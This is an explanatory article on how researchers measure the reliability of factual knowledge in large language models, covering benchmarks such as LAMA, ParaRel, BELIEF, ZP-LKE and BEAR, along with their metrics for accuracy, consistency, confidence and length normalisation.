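# Measuring how reliably large language models know facts

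## Facts as triples and what reliable knowledge of them means

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. In the process it picks up facts. For example, most models continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without looking anything up. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to measure how many such facts a model holds. This is difficult because a model contains no list of facts to inspect. Researchers can only give it text and examine the output or, where the developer allows it, the probabilities and internal numbers behind the output. The output depends on how a question is worded, so a model that answers one wording correctly may fail on another.

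### Triples, aliases and templates

Most of these measurements represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o), such as (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright). The triples usually come from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Every item in Wikidata has an identifier, which distinguishes Elvis Presley the singer (Q303) from *Elvis Presley* the album (Q610926). Relations have identifiers too, such as P37 for "official language". Entries also list aliases, such as "Swan of Avon" for William Shakespeare. A subject can have several objects for the same relation, as with Marie Curie, who was both a physicist and a chemist.

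A language model processes strings of text, not the identifiers. As Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, we can compute the probability that a model produces the word "Shakespeare" but not the probability that it produces the entity Shakespeare. To test a triple, researchers must therefore put it into words using a template, a sentence or question pattern that expresses the relation and leaves a slot for the subject. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Factual Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, test the triple (Cunter, is located in, Switzerland) as a sentence to finish ("Cunter is located in"), as a question ("Which country is Cunter situated in?") and as a statement that the model must judge true or false.

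A Wikidata triple may be true even if no text in a model's training data states it. Many tests therefore draw on *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), a dataset that matches 11 million Wikidata triples with 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles. Training data usually includes Wikipedia, so a model has probably been trained on text that states these facts. The matching is automatic and relies on "distant supervision", the assumption that a text that mentions the subject and object of a known triple also expresses the relation between them.

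That assumption can be wrong. The sample record on the *T-REx* website links (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence of the Andorra article, where "Catalan" only labels the country's name in that language. The sentence about the official language comes much later. Crowd workers who checked the dataset judged whether the document as a whole stated the triple, and the Andorra record meets that standard. The record also works for someone who only wants a true fact that Wikipedia states, but it would mislead someone who used the matched sentence as a prompt.

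### The probability of an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A long word or a name usually takes several tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps. For a prompt q and an answer a that consists of tokens a₁ to aₙ:

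$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model completing the prompt "William Shakespeare worked as a" assigns the token "play" a probability of 0.30 and, after "play", assigns "wright" 0.80. The answer probability of "playwright" is then 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. If "merchant" is a single token with probability 0.28, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, partly because the right one's probability is a product of two token probabilities.

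There are two common repairs. The first is to take the n-th root of the product, which gives the geometric average probability per token, about 0.49 for "playwright" and 0.28 for "merchant". The second is to add up the probabilities of the different names for the right answer. If "dramatist" has a probability of 0.09, the two correct words total 0.33 and again exceed "merchant", without a correction for length.

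The choice changes real rankings as well. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. By the plain product, the correct "Volvo" scored 0.012 and the incorrect "BMW Group" 0.001. After correction for length "BMW Group" was narrowly ahead, 0.114 to 0.110. (Both were far behind plain "BMW". B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.)

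### LAMA and the filled blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gave the field its first standard form with a test called LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) counts LAMA among the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They then filled in the subject, blanked out the object, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens for the gap. The model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the correct object first.

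The largest part of LAMA was about 34,000 T-REx facts in 41 relations. BERT-large, a Google model that reads the text on both sides of a gap, was the best model of the time and ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of these facts. A rule that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most frequent object scored 22.0% on the same facts. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on relations where both sides can have many partners. On dates of birth, which came from a different source, it scored 1.4%.

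Testing each fact with a single template can make a model's score too low or too high. Petroni and colleagues found both better and worse wordings for some relations, and argued that their numbers were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. Another wording may well bring out more facts. But a correct filling can also come from a loose association between words, as they warn about BERT's results, and this makes the score too high. One template per fact gives no way to tell which error is larger.

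Other limits came from the fill-in-the-blank format. LAMA included only objects that fit in a single token, because generating longer answers involves extra settings that would have made the comparison less clear. It also accepted only one spelling of each answer. For the political party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and "Labor" fifth. The reference answer was "Labor", so the prediction counted as wrong when only the top-ranked answer was scored.

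Later models mostly generate text from left to right, so they cannot use words that follow a gap. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what such models recall. Researchers have since moved to questions or to templates that end just before the object.

### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

LAMA measures accuracy, the share of prompts that a model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model would still answer correctly if the prompt called the same subject by another name. Dong and colleagues gave the prompt "William Shakespeare's job" to Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model that Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions, and it answered "playwright". When they asked for the job of the Swan of Avon, an alias for Shakespeare, it answered "boatman". Two related models also got the alias wrong, with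 LLaMA producing a British cargo ship and Vicuna a paddle steamer.

Alpaca would pass a test that used only the first prompt and fail one that used only the second. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to differently worded prompts for the same fact, and Alpaca is not consistent here. But a model that answered "boatman" to both prompts would be consistent and have an accuracy of zero. The goal is therefore to measure reliability, which means giving the correct answer across different wordings and contexts. Context matters because one stray word can change a model's answer. When Wang and colleagues put "England." in front of a question about the location of Cunter, the answer changed from Switzerland to England.

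It is less clear exactly what Alpaca failed to know. It may have known Shakespeare's occupation only weakly. More likely, judging by the boats, it did not connect the nickname with Shakespeare, which is a separate fact. A test that uses many aliases always measures knowledge of the aliases along with knowledge of the fact itself. This is a problem for someone who wants to repair the model and needs to know which of the two is weak, but not for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on its answers.

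### What counts as knowing

"The model knows this fact" has no single agreed meaning. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. In their running example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, agreed that platypuses are mammals, but also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. On the strictest definition, knowledge is a true belief that fits with everything else one believes, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On a pragmatic definition, where a known fact is one that supports mostly correct predictions, it does. The strict verdict seems harsh, because many people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning mammals in general.

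Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. The groups also disagreed about how to define knowledge. Of the computer scientists, 52% accepted true belief as sufficient for knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers rejected this definition.

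This disagreement affects how much a model is found to know. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions. A model *encodes* a fact if more than half of its gradable responses are correct on at least one prompt that reproduces the original Wikipedia context. It *knows* the fact if it meets the same threshold on each of four questions, two asking for the object and two, in reverse, for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts in the test, but without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, they fail to meet the definition of knowing on 25–33%. The paper also replaces the strict triple with a proposition that links two entities, because sentences in real documents often express relations too complex for a single label.

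The word "know" is imprecise, so anyone who builds a measure of it has choices to make, starting with what to ask the model. LAMA uses one template per fact, and ParaRel, a later test, uses several paraphrases. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) object to fixed questions altogether, because these reveal only what the designer thought to ask about. They instead prompt a model to state everything it can about an entity as triples, then check the result against Wikipedia and web documents. However, the model may leave out facts that it would have stated if asked about them.

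A test of factual knowledge must also define which answers count as correct. The same answer can be spelled or written differently, as with "Labour" and "Labor" or "New York City" and "NYC". A question can also have more than one correct answer, since Curie was both a physicist and a chemist. Exact string matching marks harmless variations as wrong. Many recent studies have a second language model judge the answers, which allows more variation but introduces its own errors.

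The score can record whether the answer is right or wrong, or it can use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues argue for using the probability because two models may both put the correct answer first, one with near certainty and the other only narrowly, and accuracy scores them the same. Their metric, MONITOR, measures how much this probability changes when the wording or context changes.

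A model may give an answer a high probability for reasons that have little to do with the fact in question. For example, Dong and colleagues note that a model can guess the native language of the French actor Jean Marais from the sound of his name. Some measures therefore compare the answer's probability with a baseline, the probability of the same answer when the prompt leaves the subject or the relation unspecified. Dong and colleagues' metric, KaRR, divides the answer's probability by this baseline. LAMA has no such correction, and the 22.0% scored by the most-frequent-object rule gives some idea of how high a model can score by guessing.

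Finally, a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold. Dong and colleagues set theirs at a KaRR score of 22, because at that value the share of facts that GPT2-XL, an older model, was counted as knowing matched the share that human judges had found in a sample of 200. Calderon and colleagues chose one half as a natural majority and report that their findings hold at other values. The rule for combining prompts acts as a second, less visible threshold, because requiring a model to pass on more wordings makes it look less knowledgeable. If a model has a 90% chance of passing on each wording, and we crudely assume that the results are independent, it passes on all of four wordings about 66% of the time and on all of ten about 35% of the time.

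## Asking for one fact in many wordings

### The size of the wording effect

Wang and colleagues measured how much the form of a prompt matters for a single relation, "country", using 931 facts such as Cunter's location in Switzerland. They gave 12 open models sentences to finish, questions to answer and statements to judge as true or false, with seven paraphrases for each kind of task. For the false statements, they averaged the results over five wrong answers per fact. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the models. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

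| Model | Finishing a sentence | Answering a question | Accepting true statements | Rejecting false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 34.89 | 73.25 | 91.19 | 85.67 |
| BLOOMZ-1b1 | 14.96 | 28.29 | 0.11 | 99.89 |
| Galactica-1b3 | 2.36 | 46.43 | 86.05 | 12.29 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 51.47 | 31.01 | 88.05 | 78.78 |
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 67.94 | 87.72 | 96.99 | 86.69 |

Vicuna-7b scored more than twice as high on questions as on unfinished sentences, but Flan-T5-XXL did better on the sentences, so no single format suits every model. BLOOMZ-1b1 labelled almost every statement false. It would get a nearly perfect score on a test made up only of false statements, but on an even mix of true and false ones it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Galactica-1b3 tended to label statements true and would score 49% on the even mix.

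Some of this variation has causes other than unstable knowledge. "Cunter is located in" can be correctly completed with "the Alps", while "Which country is Cunter situated in?" can only be answered with a country. This ambiguity probably explains some of Vicuna's 38-point gap. Judging a statement is also a different task from producing a name. To isolate the effect of wording, a test needs prompts with the same meaning and the same answer format.

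### ParaRel and agreement between paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built such a test, ParaRel, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They started with LAMA's one template per relation and added paraphrases from an automatically made collection, from Wikipedia sentences and from their own knowledge of English. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations. For example, "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]" both give the network that first showed a TV series. Graduate students compared a sample of the new templates with LAMA's originals, and their judgments matched the intended ones for 95.5% of the paraphrases.

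ParaRel's consistency score is the share of template pairs that produce the same answer. For a fact with n templates and top-ranked answers ŷ₁ to ŷₙ:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_l]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Elazar and colleagues applied the score only to the 31 relations where each subject has one correct object, because two different answers can both be right for a relation like "shares a border with". They also had the model choose among the objects that occur with the relation, not from its whole vocabulary. Limiting the choices makes the test easier, so unrestricted answers would probably agree even less often.

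The score takes no account of whether the answers are correct. These are four of BERT-large's results, each with three templates and therefore three pairs:

| Subject | Correct answer | Answers given | Consistency | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales (capital) | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 100% | 100% |
| Yahoo! Messenger (developer) | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 100% | 0% |
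| Nissan Livina Geniss (manufacturer) | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 33% | 33% |
| Adriaan Pauw (birthplace) | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0% | 33% |

The model gives the same wrong answer about Yahoo! Messenger in every wording, even though the correct answer is part of the product's name. For the Nissan, the only two answers that agree are wrong. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, Consistent-Acc, which counts a fact only if every template for the relation produces the correct object. Of these four facts, only the capital of Wales passes.

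Across all relations, BERT-large had an accuracy of 48.1% with LAMA's original templates, a consistency of 61.1% and a Consistent-Acc of 29.5%. A rule that always names the relation's most common object was 100% consistent and scored 23.1% on the other two measures, which put it ahead of three of the seven models on Consistent-Acc. Requiring a correct answer to every wording removes many lucky guesses, but not those that stay the same whatever the wording. Consistent-Acc is also stricter for relations with more templates, and ParaRel has only two for one relation and 20 for another.

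Another way to separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones is to give them opposite signs. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) does this when it compares a model's answer to a short question with its answer to the same question inside a longer request. A fact scores +1 if both answers are correct, −1 if both are incorrect and 0 if only one is. Scored this way, the Yahoo! Messenger pair in the table would get −1 and the Wales pair +1.

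Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it to produce similar probabilities for paraphrased templates, while continuing to train it to fill in blanks. Consistency on 25 relations held out of the training rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. When they left out the fill-in-the-blank training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%, so much of the agreement was on wrong answers.

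ParaRel changes the template and keeps the subject's name fixed. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the template fixed and compares 13 models' answers when the question uses a different name for the same entity. Changes in spelling, capitals or accents made little difference, but alternative names and abbreviations changed the answers much more often, as in the "Swan of Avon" example.

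### How far accuracy moves, and how confident the model is

ParaRel has about nine templates per relation, which cover only a few of the ways to ask for a fact. BELIEF, the benchmark in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, uses 100 per relation. The researchers wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each template 19 times, and filtered the results by hand. Combining the templates with aliases for the subjects gives about 6.5 million prompts, or roughly 260 for each pair of subject and relation.

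BELIEF adds two measures to accuracy and consistency. One is fluctuation, or how much accuracy varies with the choice of prompts. The researchers draw one prompt at random for each fact, compute the accuracy on that set, and repeat this 50,000 times. Llama2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, averaged 33.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points and 26 points between the best and worst draws. So two researchers who each picked reasonable templates could report very different scores for the same model. A spread this wide suggests that each draw used one template for all the facts of a relation, because the effects of independent choices for some 24,600 facts would almost cancel out. When four solved examples in the same template preceded each prompt, the average rose to 66.2% and the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

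BELIEF's consistency score is harder to interpret than ParaRel's, because BELIEF includes relations with several correct objects. With the four examples, Llama2-7B had an average accuracy of 66.2% but a consistency of only 41.6%. At that accuracy, it must have answered both prompts correctly in at least about 43% of prompt pairs. Some pairs of correct answers must therefore have counted as inconsistent, perhaps because one named the guitar and the other the piano for a musician who plays both.

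The other added measure is overconfidence, the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. For a model that writes free text, the researchers sample 100 answers and define confidence as the share that match the model's main answer. A model with an average confidence of 80% that is right 55% of the time has an overconfidence of 0.25. Without examples, Llama2-7B was underconfident, scoring −0.11, while the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions scored +0.26. The formula sorts the prompts into ten equal groups by confidence, then averages the groups' differences between confidence and accuracy, keeping their signs. Overconfidence in one group can therefore cancel underconfidence in another, so a score near zero does not guarantee that a model's confidence is a good guide to any particular answer.

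Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat the wordings in a test as a sample of all wordings with the same meaning, and give a method for estimating how many a test needs. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, were still quite sensitive to phrasing.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases. But in some cases the answers to 23% or more of the questions switched between right and wrong, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

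Stronger models lose fewer correct answers when a question is reworded, but they still lose some. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. They tested these on questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. On a set of simple factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.8% when given a single paraphrase, and on 25.3% it failed for at least one of five paraphrases. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, failed on 32.9% and 46.4%. Everyday rewording should cause fewer errors than paraphrases designed to cause them. The figures also leave out questions that a model got wrong in the original wording but right when reworded.

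### Searching for the best prompt

If the wording matters so much, researchers can look for the wording that works best. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) argued that a failed prompt does not show that the model lacks the fact, since the model may have learned it from sentences of a different form. Better prompts should therefore raise the lower bound that LAMA's single templates give on what a model knows.

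Their collection, LPAQA, is the automatically made one that ParaRel later drew on. It contains prompts from two sources. The researchers searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact and turned the words connecting them into templates. They also paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back. Then they tested the candidates on a separate set of facts and either kept the most accurate template for each relation or combined several. To combine T templates, they computed a score for each possible object y of a subject x:

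$$s(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

Here tᵢ is a template and wᵢ is its weight, which the method learns separately for each relation. Because of the logarithm, an object scores much lower if any of the main templates makes it very unlikely.

With LAMA's handwritten templates, BERT-base had an accuracy of 31.1%. The best single templates raised this to 34.1%, and the weighted combination raised it to 39.6%. Small edits sometimes had large effects. For example, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for a player's position on the field raised its accuracy by 23 points.

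However, a prompt can score higher because its wording gives away part of the answer, not because it draws out more knowledge. For the relation "position held", "x is elected y" scored 7.9 points higher than "x has the position of y". Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that "elected" rules out posts such as professor and favours ones such as president.

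*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that a template asking for the wrong fact can score higher than one asking for the right fact. When BERT-large was tested on where people worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. The birth template leads the model towards cities that are common answers in LAMA. To check this, Cao and colleagues hid both the subject and the object and recorded which answers the model favoured from the template alone. Templates scored better when these answers were closer to the distribution of answers in LAMA.

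They also built a new test, WIKI-UNI, in which all the correct answers for a relation are equally frequent. With the handwritten templates, BERT-large's score fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Part of this drop may reflect a real lack of knowledge, since balancing the answers brings in more facts about obscure places and people. But the model's predictions hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers per relation made up 52% of its predictions on WIKI-UNI, where the five most frequent correct answers cover under 8% of the facts.

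Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that common answers account for some of their gain. When they gave every distinct answer equal weight, regardless of how common it was, their best method improved BERT-base by 3.8 points instead of 8.5. But they also reported large gains on a version of LAMA without the facts that a model can guess from names, so the better prompts did bring out some additional knowledge. A template's bias can also hide knowledge. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) describes a religion prompt that steered the model away from the correct answer, "Muslim". The model gave that answer once the researchers had corrected for the bias.

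### Leaving the wording out

Khan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by removing the wording altogether. Their method, the Zero-Prompt Latent Knowledge Estimator (ZP-LKE), relies on a language model's ability to continue a pattern. To test whether a model knows Einstein's year of birth, they take other people whose birth years they know and write each name followed by the year. They then add Einstein's name at the end:

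*Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein*

The input doesn't mention birth, so the model has to infer from the examples how the names and numbers are related, and then produce 1879. In general, the input for subject x is x₁ y₁ … xₙ yₙ x, separated only by spaces. This format works for any model and any relation, so Khan and colleagues could compare 49 open models without writing prompts for each.

They score the result in two ways. In free generation, the model continues the text for a fixed number of tokens, and the answer counts as correct if the true object appears among them. In the choice test, they compute the answer probability of 100 objects, the true one and 99 from other facts with the same relation. The model passes if the true object has the highest probability, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. The choice test removes most answer-format problems, but it uses the plain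 product of token probabilities, which puts long names at a disadvantage.

Khan and colleagues compared the method with prompts from Jiang and colleagues' work on 12 relations and four open models. The figures are the average share of facts that the models got right:

| Test | Handwritten prompts | Mined prompts | ZP-LKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Choice among 100 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

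The gain over handwritten prompts shrinks from 16 points in free generation to 7 in the choice test. This suggests that more than half of the gain came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Cao and colleagues found something similar with BERT-large. Ten examples raised its accuracy from 30.36% to 36.23%, but among candidates of the right type, the correct answer fell in rank almost as often as it rose.

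The comparison also favours ZP-LKE because Khan and colleagues used three randomly chosen prompts of each kind per relation, not the best ones, and gave ZP-LKE 50 examples but the prompts none. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, they also tried putting the prompts' words between the subject and object of each example, instead of just a space. The space worked about as well as the words, and better for some models. So the benefit seems to come mainly from the examples, and leaving out the words seems to make little difference.

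The method needs many examples because they have to convey the question as well as the format. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with the birth year of the Nobel laureate Peter Grünberg. Llama2-7B gave 2007 after one example and the correct year, 1939, after four. On a larger set of laureates, accuracy rose and became steadier as the number of examples grew, and models with more factual knowledge needed fewer examples. The researchers chose to use 50 examples for all models.

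The examples must also be correct. In a list of 200 laureates and their birth years, Mistral-7B came to assign the correct years an average probability of about 0.85. When Khan and colleagues replaced 40 of the entries with invented people, the probabilities for the real people around them barely changed. When they instead gave 40 real laureates false birth years, the probabilities for neighbouring entries fell sharply. This may be because false years for familiar people suggest that the list is about something other than birth, whereas an unknown name with a year still fits the pattern. An error rate of 20% is high, but applying the method to a database with many mistakes could lead researchers to underestimate what a model knows.

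Leaving out the words doesn't remove every hint either. Fifty examples show the model which answers are common, so a list in which most people speak French would encourage it to guess French. The choice test has a similar limit, since *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* found that the wording of the options also matters in ordinary multiple-choice tests.

That 2026 paper reports that rewording only the incorrect options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12 to 13%. Names of people and places are harder to reword than full sentences, but many have aliases.

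### Finding the most knowledge and measuring reliability

LPAQA and ZP-LKE aim to bring out as many facts as possible, while ParaRel's strict score counts only the facts a model gets right in every wording. The results can differ widely for the same model. With ParaRel's templates, BERT-large got 65.7% of facts right with at least one template, 48.1% with LAMA's original template and 29.5% with every template.

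BELIEF's larger set of prompts widens the gap. Llama3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, averaged 34.3% accuracy without examples in the prompt. With the best template for each relation it reached 71.0%, and it answered 87.6% of facts correctly on at least one prompt. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* treats the last figure as an approximate upper limit on the facts in the model. That limit is probably too high, because a single lucky answer is enough for a fact to count. If each of 260 prompts had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, a fact missing from the model would still be counted about 93% of the time. Real prompts are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. But as researchers add prompts, this count can only rise, while a strict count that requires a correct answer on every prompt can only fall.

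Four examples in the same template raised Llama3-8B's average from 34.3% to 72.7%, but the share of facts that at least one prompt brought out barely changed, at 86.3%. The examples seem to have made it easier for the model to produce facts that some other wording could already bring out. A high score on ZP-LKE, which uses 50 examples, likewise shows what a model can produce with a lot of help, but not how often it will answer a plain question correctly.

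Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether training put a fact into the model needs a lenient test, with some protection against lucky guesses. Someone who uses a model to fill a database can choose one template and keep it, so only that template's accuracy matters. But a developer cannot choose how members of the public will word their questions, so the average accuracy over many wordings, or the share of facts the model gets right in all of them, is a better guide for public use.

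Khan and colleagues add that their test and an ordinary prompt show different things, even when the model answers both correctly. A model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has connected Germany and Berlin in the same way as the other pairs, but it may not know that this connection is called "capital". Completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" shows that the model knows the word, but not that it connects the pair with France and Paris. Neither result guarantees that the model can use the fact elsewhere, for example to work out which city the German parliament meets in.

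## Ranking the correct answer above wrong ones

### Answers that just miss

An accuracy score depends only on the answer a model produces. If that answer is wrong, the fact counts as a failure, whether the correct answer was a close second or had almost no probability.

The answer a model produces is not always its most probable one. Programs often generate text by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.4 as the first token and "Paris" 0.3. If the 0.4 then splits evenly between New York, New Delhi, New Orleans and New Haven, each gets 0.1. Greedy decoding starts with "New" and so cannot produce "Paris", although "Paris" is three times as probable as any of the four. The effect is usually small for short answers. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and took the one with the highest answer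 probability, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 22.3%.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the correct answer ranks just below a model's top choice. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. The paper's metric, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most probable tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama3-8B scored 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5.

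The model probably holds some of those extra facts, but a top-five hit can also be a guess. If a question asks for a continent, five tokens cover most of the possible answers. The matching rule is also loose. A token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "player" would be a hit for "playwright". When Tao and colleagues scored the model's actual answers, it got 9.8% right on questions about the most popular entities and less on the others, so even the 17.2% may include some wrong answers.

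The prompt also let the model answer "unsure". Blocking that response raised accuracy on the popular entities from 9.8% to 13.6%. So the model had ranked some correct answers just below "unsure", but far fewer than one would expect from the 57.9%.

### One true statement among false ones

A stricter test compares complete answers and fixes the wrong ones in advance. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, write one true and several false statements for each fact and check which of them a model finds most probable. Their example uses the capital of Uganda:

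| Statement | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum:

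$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A score closer to zero means a more probable statement, so the true statement ranks first here and the model passes. The words "The capital of Uganda is" add the same amount to all four scores, so they don't affect the ranking.

This method works for models that generate text from left to right and, with a change, for models like BERT that fill in gaps. A gap-filling model has no left-to-right probability for a sentence, so Wiland and colleagues hide one token at a time, record the probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and add up the logarithms. If a word consists of several tokens, they also hide the word's later tokens, because "play" is easy to guess while "wright" is still visible. The resulting pseudo-log-likelihood is not on the same scale as an ordinary log-likelihood. But each model's scores are only used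 to rank statements within that model, so the share of facts each model gets right can be compared across models. Wiland and colleagues compared 22 models of both kinds.

Scoring whole statements also removes LAMA's restriction to single-token answers, which excluded many facts, though which facts varied by model. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, splits 88% of the names in a list of 194 countries into several tokens.

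The BEAR dataset has 7,731 facts, each with a single correct answer. Within a relation, every answer is equally frequent, so a model gains no advantage by always naming the same one. In LAMA, by contrast, "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 72% of the questions about continents, because the sample from Wikidata included so many small Antarctic islands. Wiland and colleagues also left out subjects whose names give away the answer, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its maker.

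### The choice of false answers

The number of false answers determines how often a model can be right by guessing. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026), which used BEAR to test newer models, reports an average of 6.5 options for relations in which several subjects can share an answer. There are 60 options where each answer belongs to only one subject. Random guessing would succeed about 15% of the time with 6.5 options, less than 2% with 60, and 1% in Khan and colleagues' choice among 100 objects. Scores from these tests are therefore not directly comparable.

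The options also affect how confident a model appears to be. Kissling and colleagues convert the log-likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 100% over the options. In the Uganda example, this gives Kampala 65%, assuming natural logarithms. Removing Bandar Seri Begawan from the list would raise Kampala to 88% without any change to the model. Kissling and colleagues found that most models were overconfident on this measure, but less so when there were more options. Averaging over five templates also helped. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, it reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 11.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

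It also matters how similar the false answers are to the true one. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model that had learned facts from English text could also produce them in Persian, after further training on Persian text with those facts removed. It tested the same 500 facts with two sets of false answers. One set was drawn at random from the relation's other objects. The other was deliberately close to the truth. For a capital, it included the country's largest other city and the capitals of neighbouring countries. For a person's birthplace, it included cities in the region that the person's name suggests.

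The model seemed to have carried over much more knowledge when the wrong answers were random than when they were close to the correct one. A model can use a Persian name to choose an Iranian city over Buenos Aires, but not to choose between two Iranian cities. BEAR also takes its wrong answers from the relation's other objects, so models probably answer some of its questions correctly by using such cues. However, close wrong answers can make a model seem to know less than it does. If a model has learned that someone died in Iran, but not in which city, a test with only Iranian cities gives it no credit for knowing the country.

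### Correcting for length

BEAR simply adds up the log-likelihoods of the tokens, which gives short answers an advantage. The usual correction, length normalisation, divides the sum by the length of the answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two versions, one that divides by the number of tokens and one that divides by the number of bytes, which in English is nearly the same as the number of characters:

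$$S_{\text{token}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{\text{tokens in } a} \qquad S_{\text{byte}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{\text{bytes in } a}$$

The token version is the logarithm of the geometric average probability per token, so it depends on how a model splits words. If two models both give "playwright" a probability of 0.24, the one that stores it as two tokens gets a better score than the one that stores it as a single token. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, explains that some widely used test software divides by characters for this reason. It adds that the choice makes little difference when the answers are fairly long or similar in length.

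In the earlier invented example, "merchant" scored higher than "playwright" without a correction, but clearly lower on the average per token. On the average per character, "playwright" scored only slightly higher, at −0.143 against −0.159.

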